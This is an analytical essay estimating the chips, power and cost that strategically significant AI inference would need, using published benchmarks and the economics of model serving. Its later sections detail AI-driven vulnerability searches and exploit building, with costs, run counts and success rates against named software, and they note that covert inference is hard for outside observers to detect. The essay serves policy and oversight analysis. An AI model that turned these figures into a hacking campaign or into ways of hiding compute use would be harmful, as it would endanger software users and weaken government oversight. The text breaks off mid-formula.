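# The compute footprint of strategically significant AI inference

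## Why the computing cost of running AI matters to outside observers

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of software or the next step of a plan. To train a model, a developer adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well, and then adjusts them further on tasks with graded answers. A developer trains a given model once, but users may run it millions of times a day, and every run occupies chips and uses electricity for as long as it lasts.

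Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so tokens are the natural unit for measuring inference. A short chatbot reply uses a few hundred tokens. An agent is one running copy of a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. It uses far more tokens because it reads files, runs a command, looks at the result and tries again. One such task can involve hundreds of separate calls to the model, as Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

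Some uses of AI could shift the balance of power between states, and a government that wants to know whether a rival is pursuing them has little evidence except the rival's physical infrastructure. An intelligence service can count data-centre buildings, estimate how many chips they hold and work out how much power they draw, but it cannot read the queries. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are drafting marketing emails or searching for a flaw in another country's banking software. However, if the service knows roughly how much computing a given use needs, it can tell whether the existing infrastructure could support that use or whether the rival would need to build more.

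Researchers have so far given less attention to governing inference than to governing training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of ways to monitor AI chips, mostly covers mechanisms designed for training runs and notes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that the most capable models could also become increasingly invisible to the public and policymakers, because companies have strong reasons to guard a system that speeds up their own research.

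### How more inference came to buy better answers

For years, the amount of computation used for inference depended mainly on how many people were using the models, and the quality of the answers depended mainly on training. Researchers described the effect of training with scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its number of parameters, the number of tokens it was trained on and the computation used to train it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes test-time scaling, in which a trained model uses extra computation on a particular query by deliberating longer, sampling several answers, searching over partial solutions or checking the results.

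Crude ways of using more computing to get better answers worked before 2024, up to a point. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, give the example of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Its score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers had it generate many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The gain flattened out before 100 samples per problem.

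In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before replying. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach correct answers. OpenAI's chart showed that o1's scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the computation used per question. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this improvement "inference gain". They argue that it is due to reinforcement learning, since extra inference had done little for earlier models. They also point out that inference gain lets small models catch up with larger ones, within limits. For example, one technique raised an open model with 4 billion parameters to the level of OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini.

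*More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. It covers 211 software-engineering tasks and 78 hacking exercises. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. These round figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the curve AISI fitted to its data. On that curve, an hour's task would need at most about sixty times as many tokens as a minute's.

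Extra inference compute helps with some tasks much more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the test used only twelve problems and results varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

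The likely reason is that an agent can run its code or test its exploit, see that it has failed, and try something else. It cannot check medical advice this way. Newer models also gain more from a large token budget. At the current frontier, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extends the hacking tasks a model can reliably complete from about two hours of human work to about fourteen. Two governments with the same model but different amounts of computing power therefore have different capabilities, and the gap is probably wide in the very areas where a government would want an edge, such as hacking and mathematics.

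### Concentrated use and mass use

A concentrated use needs one large burst of inference on a few problems. One of AISI's tests, a practice network called The Last Ones, is a small example. An agent must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested managed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Spread over a day, 30 million tokens is about 350 tokens a second, a negligible load for a company with millions of customers.

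Mass uses of AI need many agents running continuously for months. OpenAI's research staff are a modest example. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), they use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their total usage is rising quickly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, aims to go much further, running automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work.

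If 100,000 agents (a number chosen only for illustration) each worked at the pace of that one hacking run, 30 million tokens a day, for 90 days, they would use 270 trillion tokens, nine million times as many as the single run. Converting these totals into chips and megawatts takes further steps, because the computing needed per token varies with the model and the hardware, but no plausible conversion would eliminate a difference that large.

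The footprint of a use is the chips and power it occupies and how long it runs. Its three dimensions are total work, the peak rate at which the work has to happen, and duration. Total work is the average rate multiplied by the duration, so an operator can often trade rate for duration. For example, a thousand independent attempts at a problem can run side by side in an hour or one after another over weeks. A single long chain of reasoning is less flexible because each token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips speed it up only so far.

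An operator who can wait can do a very large amount of work on a few machines without building anything. The work can run at a low rate for years in the slack, the installed capacity that customers are not using at a given moment. A short burst of heavy computing can also go unnoticed, because the company can divert chips from its customers or its own experiments for a few days. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid motion, took about 88 hours from the first agents to the result, according to the company's account as quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

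An operator has to build new capacity only if an AI workload's rate of computing is both high and sustained. Even then, the operator could turn customers away for months instead, by choice or on a government's orders, but this would be very expensive and would probably attract notice. Whether a rate counts as high also depends on how much capacity the operator already owns. A workload that would have required a new data centre in 2023 may take up only a small part of one today.

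### Deployment or training: Ord's distinction

Inference also happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many outputs, called rollouts, which the developer grades and uses to train it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, produced 16 rollouts for every question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effects of inference scaling depend most on whether the extra computation is used during training or after deployment.

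If inference compute goes mostly into deployment, meaning answering users' requests, each copy of a model becomes more expensive to run. If inference per task rises a hundredfold, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks, and a new model has less impact at launch. Deployment can also be spread across many sites, whereas training benefits from having its chips in one place. A government that watches only the largest data centres would therefore miss some of the compute used for deployment.

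A developer could instead use the computation for training. It could run heavy inference to get better answers from a model, train a new model to give those answers without the extra inference, and repeat. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself using a search that ran its network thousands of times, then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. If the same loop worked for language models, a company could make its best system much more capable without anyone outside knowing, because no customer would use the system until the company released it.

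Ord's revision that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), makes more cautious claims about regulation. In February, Ord had written that inference scaling at deployment would "derail" the practice of regulating models by the computation used to train them. In the revision, he writes that it would "potentially undermine" such rules, and adds that the most capable models will still tend to be those that had a lot of training. He also concedes that no lab has yet been seen to make the AlphaGo-style loop work for language models, which "should give pause".

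The revision goes further than the original on the observer's problem, though. It says that data-centre monitoring, chip export controls and know-your-customer rules for cloud providers are all likely to become less effective. Both versions hold that stolen and freely available models matter less when running them is the main expense, but the revision makes an exception for a kind of concentrated use, in which somebody needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as acquiring the knowledge to make a biological weapon. Inference scaling helps that person because it brings more models up to the required standard.

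The arithmetic in Ord's appendix, which is the same in both versions, shows why the exception matters. Leaving out constant factors, the computation a model uses over its lifetime is

C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class Ord takes N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 1,000. Deployment then overtakes the main training run at about 10 billion questions. A developer with a single question to answer could let the model write trillions of tokens before the overall budget changed appreciably, while doubling the inference behind every question could be felt at once. Caparelli Piochi writes that the combined inference of agents can far exceed what the model took to train. On these numbers that is true of a large fleet, but a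 single task would have to be thousands of times bigger than the week-long jobs in AISI's estimate.

In Ord's example of inference substituting for training, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the idea against public benchmark results and found that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). However, the token counts given for this, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of about 14. Both figures are close to Ord's exchange rate.

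The two disagree about how far the exchange can go. In every period of Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off as tokens increase, so a weak model cannot reach the frontier just by using more tokens. That is a fair objection to the jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, although the data are thin, lean towards short question-and-answer tests and leave out repeated sampling. In the hacking exercises of McFadyen and colleagues, no model had levelled off at 50 million tokens, which suggests that the ceiling may be much higher for long tasks that an agent can check. Ruiloba Portilla has fewer objections to the training half of Ord's argument. Inference is getting cheaper very quickly, as a developer would need in order to run the loop, but public data cannot show whether anyone is running it.

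Automated AI research does not fit neatly on either side of Ord's distinction. Agents that write code and run experiments for a developer are deployed models doing a job, but they have no outside customers, and their work goes into the next round of training. Outside observers face the difficulties of both cases, because the results stay in the lab and the load could in principle be spread over many sites.

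### Which uses count as strategically significant

A use of AI is strategically significant if success with it would change what one state can do to another, or prevent another from doing, enough to affect how the two behave. Commercial size is a poor guide to strategic significance. Writing advertisements for a billion people would take an enormous amount of inference without changing relations between states. A single agent run that found a way into the software controlling a rival's power grid might cost less than a car and still be strategically significant.

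Four kinds of use plausibly meet the definition. The first is finding flaws in software and encryption, which could let a state spy on or sabotage a rival's systems, or fix the holes in its own. The second is solving hard research problems whose answers have military or economic value. The third is weapons-relevant design, and the fourth is automated AI research, which could give one country a lead in the other three. Uses of the same kind can be either concentrated or mass. Looking for one flaw in one program takes a short burst of work, but searching all the software a large country depends on, and repeating the search after every update, could keep a great many agents busy indefinitely.

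## From tokens to chips and megawatts

An estimate for any of these uses starts with a number of tokens and has to end with something an outsider could look for, such as cabinets of chips and the power to run them. The conversion takes two divisions and a multiplication:

tokens per second = output tokens ÷ duration in seconds

racks = tokens per second ÷ tokens per second that one rack can write

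megawatts = racks × megawatts per rack

A rack here is a cabinet of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs, either the GB200 NVL72 or its higher-memory successor, the GB300 NVL72. Most of the uncertainty is in the middle step, because the same rack can generate about 400,000 tokens a second under some conditions but only a few thousand under others.

The power draw of a rack is easier to estimate. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 1.2 kilowatts for each GPU alone and 1.87 kilowatts including its share of the CPUs, network cards and cooling, or about 135 kilowatts for a rack of 72. Supermicro, which builds these racks, lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts in its *datasheet SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*. That range appears to cover only the equipment in the rack, so a building may need somewhat more power for cooling. At 135 kilowatts, one megawatt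 can power about seven racks.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The most useful source for the middle step is *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 racks could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token.

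A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it reads the whole prompt at once and stores some intermediate results for every token in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), which saves it from processing the prompt again for each word of the answer. During decoding it writes the answer one token at a time. In both phases the chips have to do arithmetic and also move data in and out of memory. These can happen at the same time, so Epoch takes the duration of a phase to be whichever is longer:

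t = max(t_compute, t_bandwidth)

For B users who each send a prompt of L tokens, the arithmetic of prefill takes

t_compute = L × B × [2N_active / F₄ + 2(d_k + d_v) × C × h × l / F₈]

The first term in the brackets is for the model's parameters. N_active is the number of parameters each token uses, and the 2 is there because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. The second term is for attention, the operation that relates a token to the C tokens in its context. It grows with the number of attention heads (h) and layers (l) and with the sizes of the stored keys and values (d_k and d_v). F₄ and F₈ are the operations per second the rack can perform in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

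For Kimi K2.6, the first term is 64 billion operations per token, or 512 trillion for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. A GB200 rack performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, so these take 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. The rack reads the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and each user's cache adds only 0.0005 milliseconds. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill when there are more than a handful of users.

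Decoding is the other way round. To write one more token for every user, the rack has to read all the parameters again, plus each user's cache:

t_bandwidth = (W + k × C × B) / M

Here W is the size of the parameters in bytes, k is the cache needed for each token of context, and M is the rack's memory bandwidth, 576 terabytes a second. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 of these steps, or about 868 + 0.5B milliseconds in total. The arithmetic takes at most 0.5B milliseconds of computation, so memory bandwidth limits decoding for any number of users.

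In *Heterogeneous Computing*, Zhao and Liu (2026) describe the same imbalance using operational intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. When an agent with a long context is generating text, operational intensity is so low that the hardware spends most of its time moving data. Adding chips doesn't fix this, because each new chip has the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic.

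### Why a rack serves many users at once

The 868 milliseconds in the decoding formula are the same for one user as for five hundred, since the rack reads the parameters once per step for everybody. Operators therefore put many requests through the model together, in a batch. They can also use the idle arithmetic units during decoding to start on the next users' prompts. With that overlap, a full cycle of 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers takes whichever is longer of the total arithmetic and the total data movement:

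t_cycle ≈ max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The rack generates 1,000 × B tokens in each cycle. A single user would get about 1,150 tokens a second from the whole rack, while a hundred users would get about 109,000 between them, or 95 times as many. Total output stops rising at about 870 users, where arithmetic limits the rack to about 667,000 tokens a second and each additional user only slows down the others.

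Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

Because of batching, an agent's footprint depends on how much other work shares its hardware. An agent running alone needs enough chips to hold the entire model (at least three GB200 GPUs for Kimi K2.6) and leaves most of their capacity idle. The same agent adds very little load when it is batched with requests from hundreds of customers. A company that already serves a model to the public can therefore run a small secret job much more cheaply than a government agency that has to set up its own machines.

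### What one rack can write

Real systems are slower than these formulas predict. Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as K2.6. It found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack from over 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used much less than a full rack.

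By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. At 135 kilowatts each, these 48,000 racks would draw about 6.5 gigawatts. Epoch calculated their combined output for three prompt lengths, assuming that each request produces 1,000 tokens and each user receives at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing that output by 48,000 gives the average per rack.

| Input tokens per request | Output of all 48,000 racks (tokens per second) | Output per rack (tokens per second) | Power needed to write 1 million tokens per second |
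|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 417,000 | 0.3 MW |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 1.1 MW |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 10,400 | 13 MW |

A prompt that is 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40, mainly because attention relates every token of the prompt to the others, so the work grows with the square of the length. By Epoch's formula, the arithmetic for reading one prompt takes about 1 millisecond at 8,000 tokens and roughly 85 milliseconds at 128,000. If each 128,000-token prompt leads to only 1,000 tokens of output, a GB200 rack can write at most about 12,000 tokens a second, even with perfect efficiency. Long contexts also slow decoding, because the rack has to read a bigger cache at every step, and they take up memory that could have held other users' caches.

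Agents have long contexts because everything they read and write stays in the prompt for the next step. NVIDIA (2026) found that in the coding and office tasks of one industry benchmark, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a benchmark from SemiAnalysis's own coding sessions. When they ran one large model on it, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens.

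On those figures, Epoch's bottom row looks like the right one for agents, but it is probably too pessimistic because Epoch assumes that the rack reads every prompt in full from scratch. An agent's prompt is mostly the same as at its previous step, and Quilici and colleagues report that more than 95% of the input can come from the cache. A system that fails to keep its cache wastes a lot of computation. In a test described in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), eight GPUs served 512 coding sessions, and 60% of their prefill work was recomputing context they had already processed. With a shared cache on solid-state drives, the same GPUs generated 3.7 times as many tokens. WEKA, one of the two companies behind the test, sells storage, but Epoch's formulas would predict an effect in the same direction.

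Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) provides a rough check on the middle row. The benchmark replayed real coding sessions, with prompts averaging about 27,000 tokens, and counted how many agents a system could serve at a fixed speed. According to Forkast, a GB300 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each. That figure counts only the GPUs' power. If each GPU draws about 1.2 kilowatts, a rack serves about 7,900 agents and generates around 158,000 tokens a second, fairly close to Epoch's 125,000. The agreement is partly luck, because the benchmark used a larger model than Kimi K2.6, which lowers throughput, and allowed cached prompts, which raises it. For agents running a model of about this size, 10,000 to 150,000 tokens a second per rack is a defensible range, and a well-run system should be in the upper part of it.

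### A worked example

The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 agents, each processing 30 million tokens a day, would process 270 trillion tokens in 90 days. The formula uses only output tokens, but published totals often include input, so it is easy to plug in the wrong number. To output 30 million tokens a day, an agent would have to write 347 tokens per second without a pause, about ten times the speed Epoch assumes for a user. Most of the 30 million must therefore be input, unless each agent runs many copies of the model at once.

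Suppose the model reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Output is then one twenty-sixth of the total, or 10.4 trillion tokens. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the fleet writes 1.34 million tokens a second. At 125,000 tokens a second per rack, it needs 10.7 racks, rounded up to 11. At 135 kilowatts each, 11 racks draw 1.5 megawatts, and many existing data centres could house them in a small part of their floor space.

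| What the 270 trillion tokens consist of | Output tokens per second | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 read for every 1,000 written | 1.34 million | 11 | 1.5 MW |
| 128,000 read for every 1,000 written | 270,000 | 26 | 3.5 MW |
| Output only, with 25,000-token prompts on top | 35 million | 278 | 38 MW |
| Output only, with 128,000-token prompts on top | 35 million | about 3,300 | 450 MW |

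The same headline number of tokens can thus correspond to anything from 1.5 to 450 megawatts, depending on how the tokens were counted. The power needed also depends on how quickly the job must be done. To finish the whole job in 88 hours, the length of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the operator in the first row would need about 260 racks and 35 megawatts.

These figures all assume that the racks are always busy. Agents often wait while a program runs or a test finishes. If many of them then need the model at once, the operator must either have spare racks or let them queue.

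### Larger models, faster agents and newer chips

Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch's overall index in May 2026, but it was already well behind the best closed models. A state pursuing a strategic advantage would presumably use a stronger and probably larger model. Epoch's notes allow a guess at the difference. The price per output token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. If, as Epoch guesses, OpenAI keeps half of the price as gross margin and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells at close to cost, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve. A rack would then generate about 33,000 tokens a second with GPT-5.5, compared with 125,000 with Kimi K2.6.

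Kimi K3, a newer open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. In NVIDIA's published results, 48 GB300 GPUs running Kimi K3 generated only 2,210 tokens a second while serving 48 requests at a time. At that rate, a full rack would generate about 3,300 tokens a second, less than a third of Epoch's lowest figure.

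Part of the reason is that each request in that test ran at 56 tokens a second. Faster output for each user means smaller batches, which leave more of the rack's capacity unused. Nexithon Technologies quotes two results for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at a time, each one got 161 tokens a second and the system generated 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, each one got 32 tokens a second, about a fifth as many, but the system generated almost 49,000, about 60 times as many.

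A person watching a chatbot reply will notice that wait, but it isn't a problem for an agent running overnight. Quilici and colleagues mention very long-running agents as a practical use for the slow, high-throughput settings. Operators of mass uses can therefore choose these settings, which need less hardware per token. Someone who needs one exploit by morning may have to use the faster settings, though the extra hardware for a single task is still small.

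Newer chips bring the footprint back down, and by more than their raw processing performance would suggest. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, one GB300 can do about as much agentic work as 25 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. It also reports that a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack does about 1.9 times as much as a nearly identical B300 in an eight-GPU server.

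Estimates of a rival's capacity usually count H100-equivalents, which measure processing performance and can understate how many agents the rival can run. A GB300 rack counts as 180 H100-equivalents but can run as many agents as about 1,800 H100s. The error also grows with time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used the index and chip sales to estimate that the world's agentic inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6, while its raw 8-bit compute grew by a factor of only 2.6. An old estimate updated in line with raw compute would therefore be too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year and, if both trends continued, by a factor of about 3 after two.

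Even from GB200 to GB300, throughput rose more than the specifications imply. GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit processing performance and the same memory bandwidth, yet SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found up to 2.83 times the throughput on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. GB300's extra memory lets an operator spread the model over the rack in layouts that don't fit on a GB200. Epoch's May estimate applied the same efficiency factors to both kinds of rack, so it may be too low for the GB300s.

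Vera Rubin is a much bigger step. On Kimi K3, with each request getting about 50 tokens a second, 32 Vera Rubin GPUs generated 41,414 tokens a second on 101 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA. That is 410 tokens a second per kilowatt, about 11 times the 37 for GB300. At this speed, running Kimi K3 at the worked example's 1.34 million output tokens a second would take about 36 megawatts on GB300s and 3.3 megawatts on Vera Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, reports a gain of up to 30 times on coding agents. The elevenfold gain is the safer figure for planning because it comes from a benchmark with common rules, while the 30-fold gain is the vendor's best case. Each Vera Rubin GPU also used about two and a half times as much power as a GB300 in that benchmark, so the figure of 135 kilowatts per rack no longer applies.

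### Why API prices are a poor guide to compute cost

Companies often describe a large AI job by its cost, which is most easily estimated by multiplying the number of tokens by the price the developer charges customers to use the model through its API. The resulting figure can greatly overstate how much hardware the job uses.

Epoch calculates that $300, reportedly the daily allowance of some Apple engineers, buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 or 5 million from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It assumes 25 input tokens per output token, with 80% of the input billed at the discounted rate for cached text. The customer therefore pays about $12 per million output tokens for Kimi and $60 for Opus, including the input.

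SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 GPU costs a very large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own, while a retail customer pays $4.00 an hour to rent one. A whole rack costs its owner about $134 an hour. At 125,000 tokens a second, the rack generates 450 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost the owner about 30 cents, one fortieth of what Kimi's customers pay.

A gap that wide is hard to reconcile with Epoch's guess that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. Moonshot may have older or less efficient hardware than the racks in Epoch's model, or its machines may sit idle for much of the day. The 30 cents is what tokens would cost on a full, well-tuned rack, and few operators can keep all their racks in that state. The price also has to cover staff, research and training the next model, and it depends on what customers are willing to pay. When chips are scarce, a developer can raise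 its prices even if its tokens cost no more to produce.

The difference matters most for a developer that uses its own model. A bill of $1 million at Opus 4.7's API prices corresponds to about 17 billion output tokens. Even if Opus needs four times as much hardware per token as Kimi K2.6, one GB200 rack could generate them in about six days, costing its owner about $20,000. But a developer that is turning customers away would also lose the revenue the rack would have earned in those six days, and the API price is the better guide to that loss.

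## Finding flaws in software and encryption

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider crash it, read its data or take control of the machine it runs on. An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability. Governments and brokers pay large sums for exploits against well-defended targets. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2024 price list on which one buyer reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways to break into an iPhone.

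The inference needed to find a vulnerability costs far less. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to search well-known programs for vulnerabilities, and reports what the searches cost.

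### A search in which most runs find nothing

For each run, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet access and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either submitted a bug report with a demonstration or reported that it had found nothing. The team assigned each copy of the model a different file so that a thousand copies wouldn't find the same bug. The model had already rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, and the team started with the files rated 5. At the end, another copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

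About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which handles video for a large part of the internet, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

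If every run has the same independent chance p of finding a particular flaw and costs c dollars, then

chance of at least one success in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

average cost per success = c ÷ p

For the OpenBSD flaw, c is about $20, and one hit in a thousand runs suggests that p is about 0.001. At that rate, a thousand runs would find the flaw only 63% of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs and $60,000. These figures are rough because one success is weak evidence for p and the runs were not independent (each had its own file). Still, $50 is clearly too low a figure for planning. An operator who would accept any of the several dozen findings would pay well under $1,000 for each.

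The search takes little compute, partly because software can check the bugs a model reports. AddressSanitizer, a standard programming tool, detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, which helps separate real memory errors from false reports. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, in part because they can be checked this way. A logic flaw, such as a login check that users can skip, may not cause a crash, and confirming it probably takes more inference or more human attention.

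Mythos Preview was much better than the older Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into exploits, which is a separate task from finding them. Given flaws in an older version of Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. However, in one piece of software that cloud companies use to isolate customers from one another, Mythos Preview found a memory flaw but could not build a working exploit.

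How much rack time the OpenBSD search used depends on whether the $20,000 is the price a customer would pay or Anthropic's own hardware cost. Customers pay about $60 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, including the charge for input, so $20,000 buys about 330 million output tokens. One GB200 rack could generate those in about three hours, if Opus needs four times as much hardware per token as Kimi K2.6. If the $20,000 is instead Anthropic's hardware cost, it covers about 150 hours, or six days, on one rack at $134 an hour.

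### Letting each attempt run longer

An operator can also spend more on each attempt. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular tested this on their own hacking exercises. They allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

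success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In this example, the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If that trend continued, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion. The gains must eventually shrink because no success rate can exceed 100%, but AISI later found that the latest models were still improving with budgets above 100 million tokens.

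Even the long attempts were cheap, costing $10 on average and always less than $60 at the 50-million-token limit. Irregular's hardest exercises cost nearly $100. If the model reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, 50 million tokens include about 1.9 million output tokens, which a rack running a model as demanding as GPT-5.5 could generate in about a minute. AISI's expense came from repeating many tasks many times. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

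Longer runs can be worse value, though. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost is very high when budgets are too small for anything to succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. A careful operator would stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start a new one.

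Breaking into a whole network takes more tokens than solving one exercise. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step practice attack, in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens for each. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Ten attempts at the full token limit would use a billion tokens, or about 20 minutes of a rack's time on the same assumptions. Mythos Preview did not complete a second practice network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but AISI later reported that a stronger version had completed it in three of ten attempts.

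These practice networks have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the target, so seven failures for every three successes could be a serious problem. An operator searching a private copy of the source code can fail 999 times without the target noticing, so extra inference helps most at this stage.

### How much the model matters

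Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort argued that the model was the less important part. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which has its own system for finding vulnerabilities. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained Mythos Preview's best-known finds. All eight models recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully reconstructed the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concludes that an operator can scan everything with cheap models, and that the wider coverage makes up for their lower intelligence.

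An obvious objection is that finding the right piece of code is most of the work. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs because nobody knew where to look, and Fort had removed that difficulty before the test began. Fort acknowledges this and describes the tests as narrow probes that do not show a small model searching a whole program by itself. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, ran a more realistic test. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a set of tools and the file containing each flaw, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. AISLE's *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* reports that a model with 4.7 billion parameters can find the same "flagship vulnerability" when it has the right software around it, but AISLE has a commercial interest in that result.

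False alarms are a further problem for the cheap approach. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code three times each. Three of them reported a vulnerability every time, and only one never did. Pesoli and colleagues have a formula for what this costs:

cost per confirmed flaw = (C_G + C_V) ÷ (N × π)

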